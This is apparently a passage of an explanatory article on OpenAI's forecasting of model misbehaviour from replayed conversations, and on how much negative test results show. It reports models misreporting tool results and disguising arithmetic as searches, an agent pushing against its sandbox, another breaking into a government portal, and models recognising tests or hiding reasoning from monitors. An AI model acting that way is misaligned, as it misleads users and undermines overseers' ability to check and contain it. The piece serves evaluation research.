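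Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where neither the old nor the new model gave an unsafe reply in the tests, so the prediction was no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. The simulation still did better, but on a few cases from only three releases. When the smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

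Evaluation awareness probably doesn't explain the difference, because Challenging Prompts come from real conversations, unlike the traditional tests that GPT-5.2 recognised almost every time. A more likely reason is that people chose these prompts for their difficulty. The rate of misbehaviour in everyday use also depends on how a model handles ordinary prompts, which are far more common.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or 6.7. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than this and some much worse:

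| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple. It was least accurate on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, occurring at 21 times the forecast rate.

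The team also compared the forecasts with the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no better overall on the scoring rule the team had registered. It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate was more stable. Large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before release which rates will change that much, so a developer can't rely on the simulation only in those cases.

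The evidence that it forecasts rates better than Challenging Prompts is also fairly weak. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce an advantage as large as the one in the original March forecasts about 13% of the time. For the April forecasts, the figure was 0.6%, but it rose to 4.7% after the team corrected an error that had put Challenging Prompts at a disadvantage. Because they made the correction after seeing the results, Williams and colleagues caution against treating this as a confirmatory finding.

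### Faults in the simulation

A forecast can be wrong because users changed or because the simulation was unrealistic. To separate the two, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users and the model were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation.

Most of the largest errors were of this kind. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the problem came from the software that generated the simulated replies, which differed from the software behind the real product, and says it has since fixed this. The software models of the guidance units in Ariane 5's flight simulations had the same weakness.

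The diagnosis is encouraging because software is easier to correct than a wrong guess about future users. Forecasts for later models will show whether the correction works.

### What past conversations leave out

The forecasts apply to the kind of conversations in the sample. The sample excluded business customers, software that connects to the model directly, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It also excluded Temporary Chats, which people with embarrassing or dangerous questions might well prefer.

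Use also changes over time. In the earlier deployments, the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes in use may not explain all of this variation, because OpenAI was also adjusting its system instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling the most recent conversations, which should resemble those after release more closely than older ones do.

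Recent conversations still can't show how people will use an ability that the old model lacked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, it behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had not revealed, and OpenAI suspended access. The blogger thezvi explains in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that OpenAI had trained the model not to give up, and that it also persisted against the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. A test made of short tasks would give a model few occasions to do this.

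OpenAI concluded that tests should match the mix and length of real tasks. It turned the failures into new tests and found that when models improved on these, they also behaved more safely in use. This is useful evidence that a test can predict behaviour outside the test, but OpenAI could write these tests only after the failures had happened.

Rare failures are another gap. If evaluators found no case of some misbehaviour in 1.3 million conversations, the rule of three would give an upper bound of

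3 / 1,300,000 ≈ 2.3 per million

This applies only to traffic like the sample, which mixes four models. For GPT-5.4 alone, with 700,000 conversations, the bound is 4.3 per million, and for each of the others it is 15 per million.

OpenAI says it can't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of a million.

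Evaluators could look harder where they expect trouble and then correct for having done so. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns explosives. A random sample of a million contains only about 1,000 of these. If evaluators instead collect 100,000 conversations about explosives and find five dangerous replies, the rate across all conversations is

5/100,000 × 1/1,000 = 5 per 100 million

Williams and colleagues propose this kind of sampling for future work. It depends on a good guess about which conversations are risky, so it would not help with a danger nobody has thought of.

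### Trying older conversations

The team also tested a sample that poorly matches current use. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, when people were talking to much older models. The researchers replayed 100,000 of them with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations from OpenAI. The WildChat replays correctly predicted 63.9% of the time which of two models would misbehave less often, compared with 50% for guessing.

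Two years of change in how people use chatbots therefore made the forecasts worse, but they were still somewhat useful. Only OpenAI has its own recent conversations, but outside researchers can get WildChat and use it for a rough independent check of this sort. The result comes from ordinary chat with OpenAI's models and might differ for other companies' models or for agents that use many tools.

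### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's work is difficult because the agent changes things as it works. It may edit a file, run a program and read the output hundreds of times in one task. If the new model takes a different step from the old one, there is no record of what would have happened next. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In 2026, agents reached real systems during testing and training. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes one that broke into an Australian government statistics portal. The isolation of such runs was therefore also an untested assumption.

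OpenAI's alternative is to have another AI model invent the tools' responses. The company tried this with about 120,000 records of coding agents working for OpenAI staff. It gave the simulating model the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

GPT-5.4 tested how realistic the results were by trying to pick the real ending of a task from a pair, one real and one simulated. When the simulation had none of this help, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of the help, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

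That is a large improvement, but the judge, GPT-5.4, also produced the simulated responses, and a model may overlook its own characteristic mistakes. The team had also repeatedly revised the simulator's instructions to fool this judge. Replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 provides firmer support, because it gave rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the paper doesn't compare this forecast with GPT-5.5's later behaviour.

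### How much a clean result is worth

A developer may test whether a model would do something seriously harmful at all, such as working covertly against the people in charge of it. In July 2026 the AI safety researcher Alexa Pan argued that finding nothing in such a test is reassuring only to the extent that the test was likely to catch a bad model.

Bayes' theorem shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that before the test a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is bad. Let d be the detection rate, the probability that the test catches a bad model, and assume that it never raises a false alarm. The model can pass by being good, with probability 0.95, or by being bad and escaping detection, with probability 0.05 × (1 − d). After a pass, the probability that it is bad is

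0.05 × (1 − d) / [0.05 × (1 − d) + 0.95]

| Detection rate | Chance that a model which passed is bad |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 0.05% |

Passing a test that catches only 10% of bad models barely changes the developer's estimate of the chance that the model is bad, however thorough the test looks. Evaluation awareness can turn a good test into a poor one. Suppose a test catches 90% of the bad models that don't recognise it and none of those that do. If half of all bad models recognise it, the test catches only 45% of them overall, and a pass leaves a 2.8% chance that the model is bad, compared with 0.5% if none recognised it.

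Adding tests helps only if they miss different bad models. Five independent tests that each catch half of all bad models would reduce the chance that a model which passes them all is bad to about 0.2%. If the same bad models recognise all five tests, the chance stays at 2.6%. Treating such tests as independent repeats the mistake of counting Ariane 5's two guidance units as independent when they shared a design.

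The starting figure of 5% is a judgement, since nobody has counted the bad models in a large collection of released ones. The detection rate is also hard to estimate. Evaluators can deliberately train models to misbehave and count how many the test catches. But these models may be easier to catch than ones that came to misbehave by accident, so the count could overstate the detection rate.

OpenAI's search for unknown kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 produced a result that depends on such an assumption. The search found no new kind in a sample of 700,000 replies, and the team concluded that none occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. At that rate, the sample would be expected to contain about 20 cases. The conclusion assumes that the search would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times.

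The evidence for that assumption is one success. When the team ran the search on simulated conversations for GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, the only new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in the period. One success in one attempt is consistent, at the 95% level, with a detection rate as low as 5%. Calculator hacking was also fairly common, and Williams and colleagues call the evidence limited.

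### Combining tests, monitoring and auditing

On 3 December 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it combines three approaches to measuring alignment. Their strengths and weaknesses differ:

| Approach | What it is good for | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Detecting changes in known faults between models | They cover only chosen risks, and a model may recognise them |
| Monitoring in training and internal use, together with Deployment Simulation | Finding out how often faults occur in realistic work | Rare faults may not appear |
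| Adversarial auditing, in which AI agents try to provoke misbehaviour | Finding faults that ordinary use seldom triggers | It doesn't show how common a fault is |

An audit that finds nothing is especially hard to interpret. RBC-Ukraine notes that the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, so finding nothing could mean that the model is safe or that the auditors had too little time.

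OpenAI considers the combination more convincing than any one approach, which follows arithmetically if the approaches would miss different bad models. But evaluators often need to read the model's chain of thought to detect deception, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. That could lower the detection rate of all three approaches at once.

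thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. A team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. If it would not be detectable, the absence of known attempts would be weak evidence that none took place.
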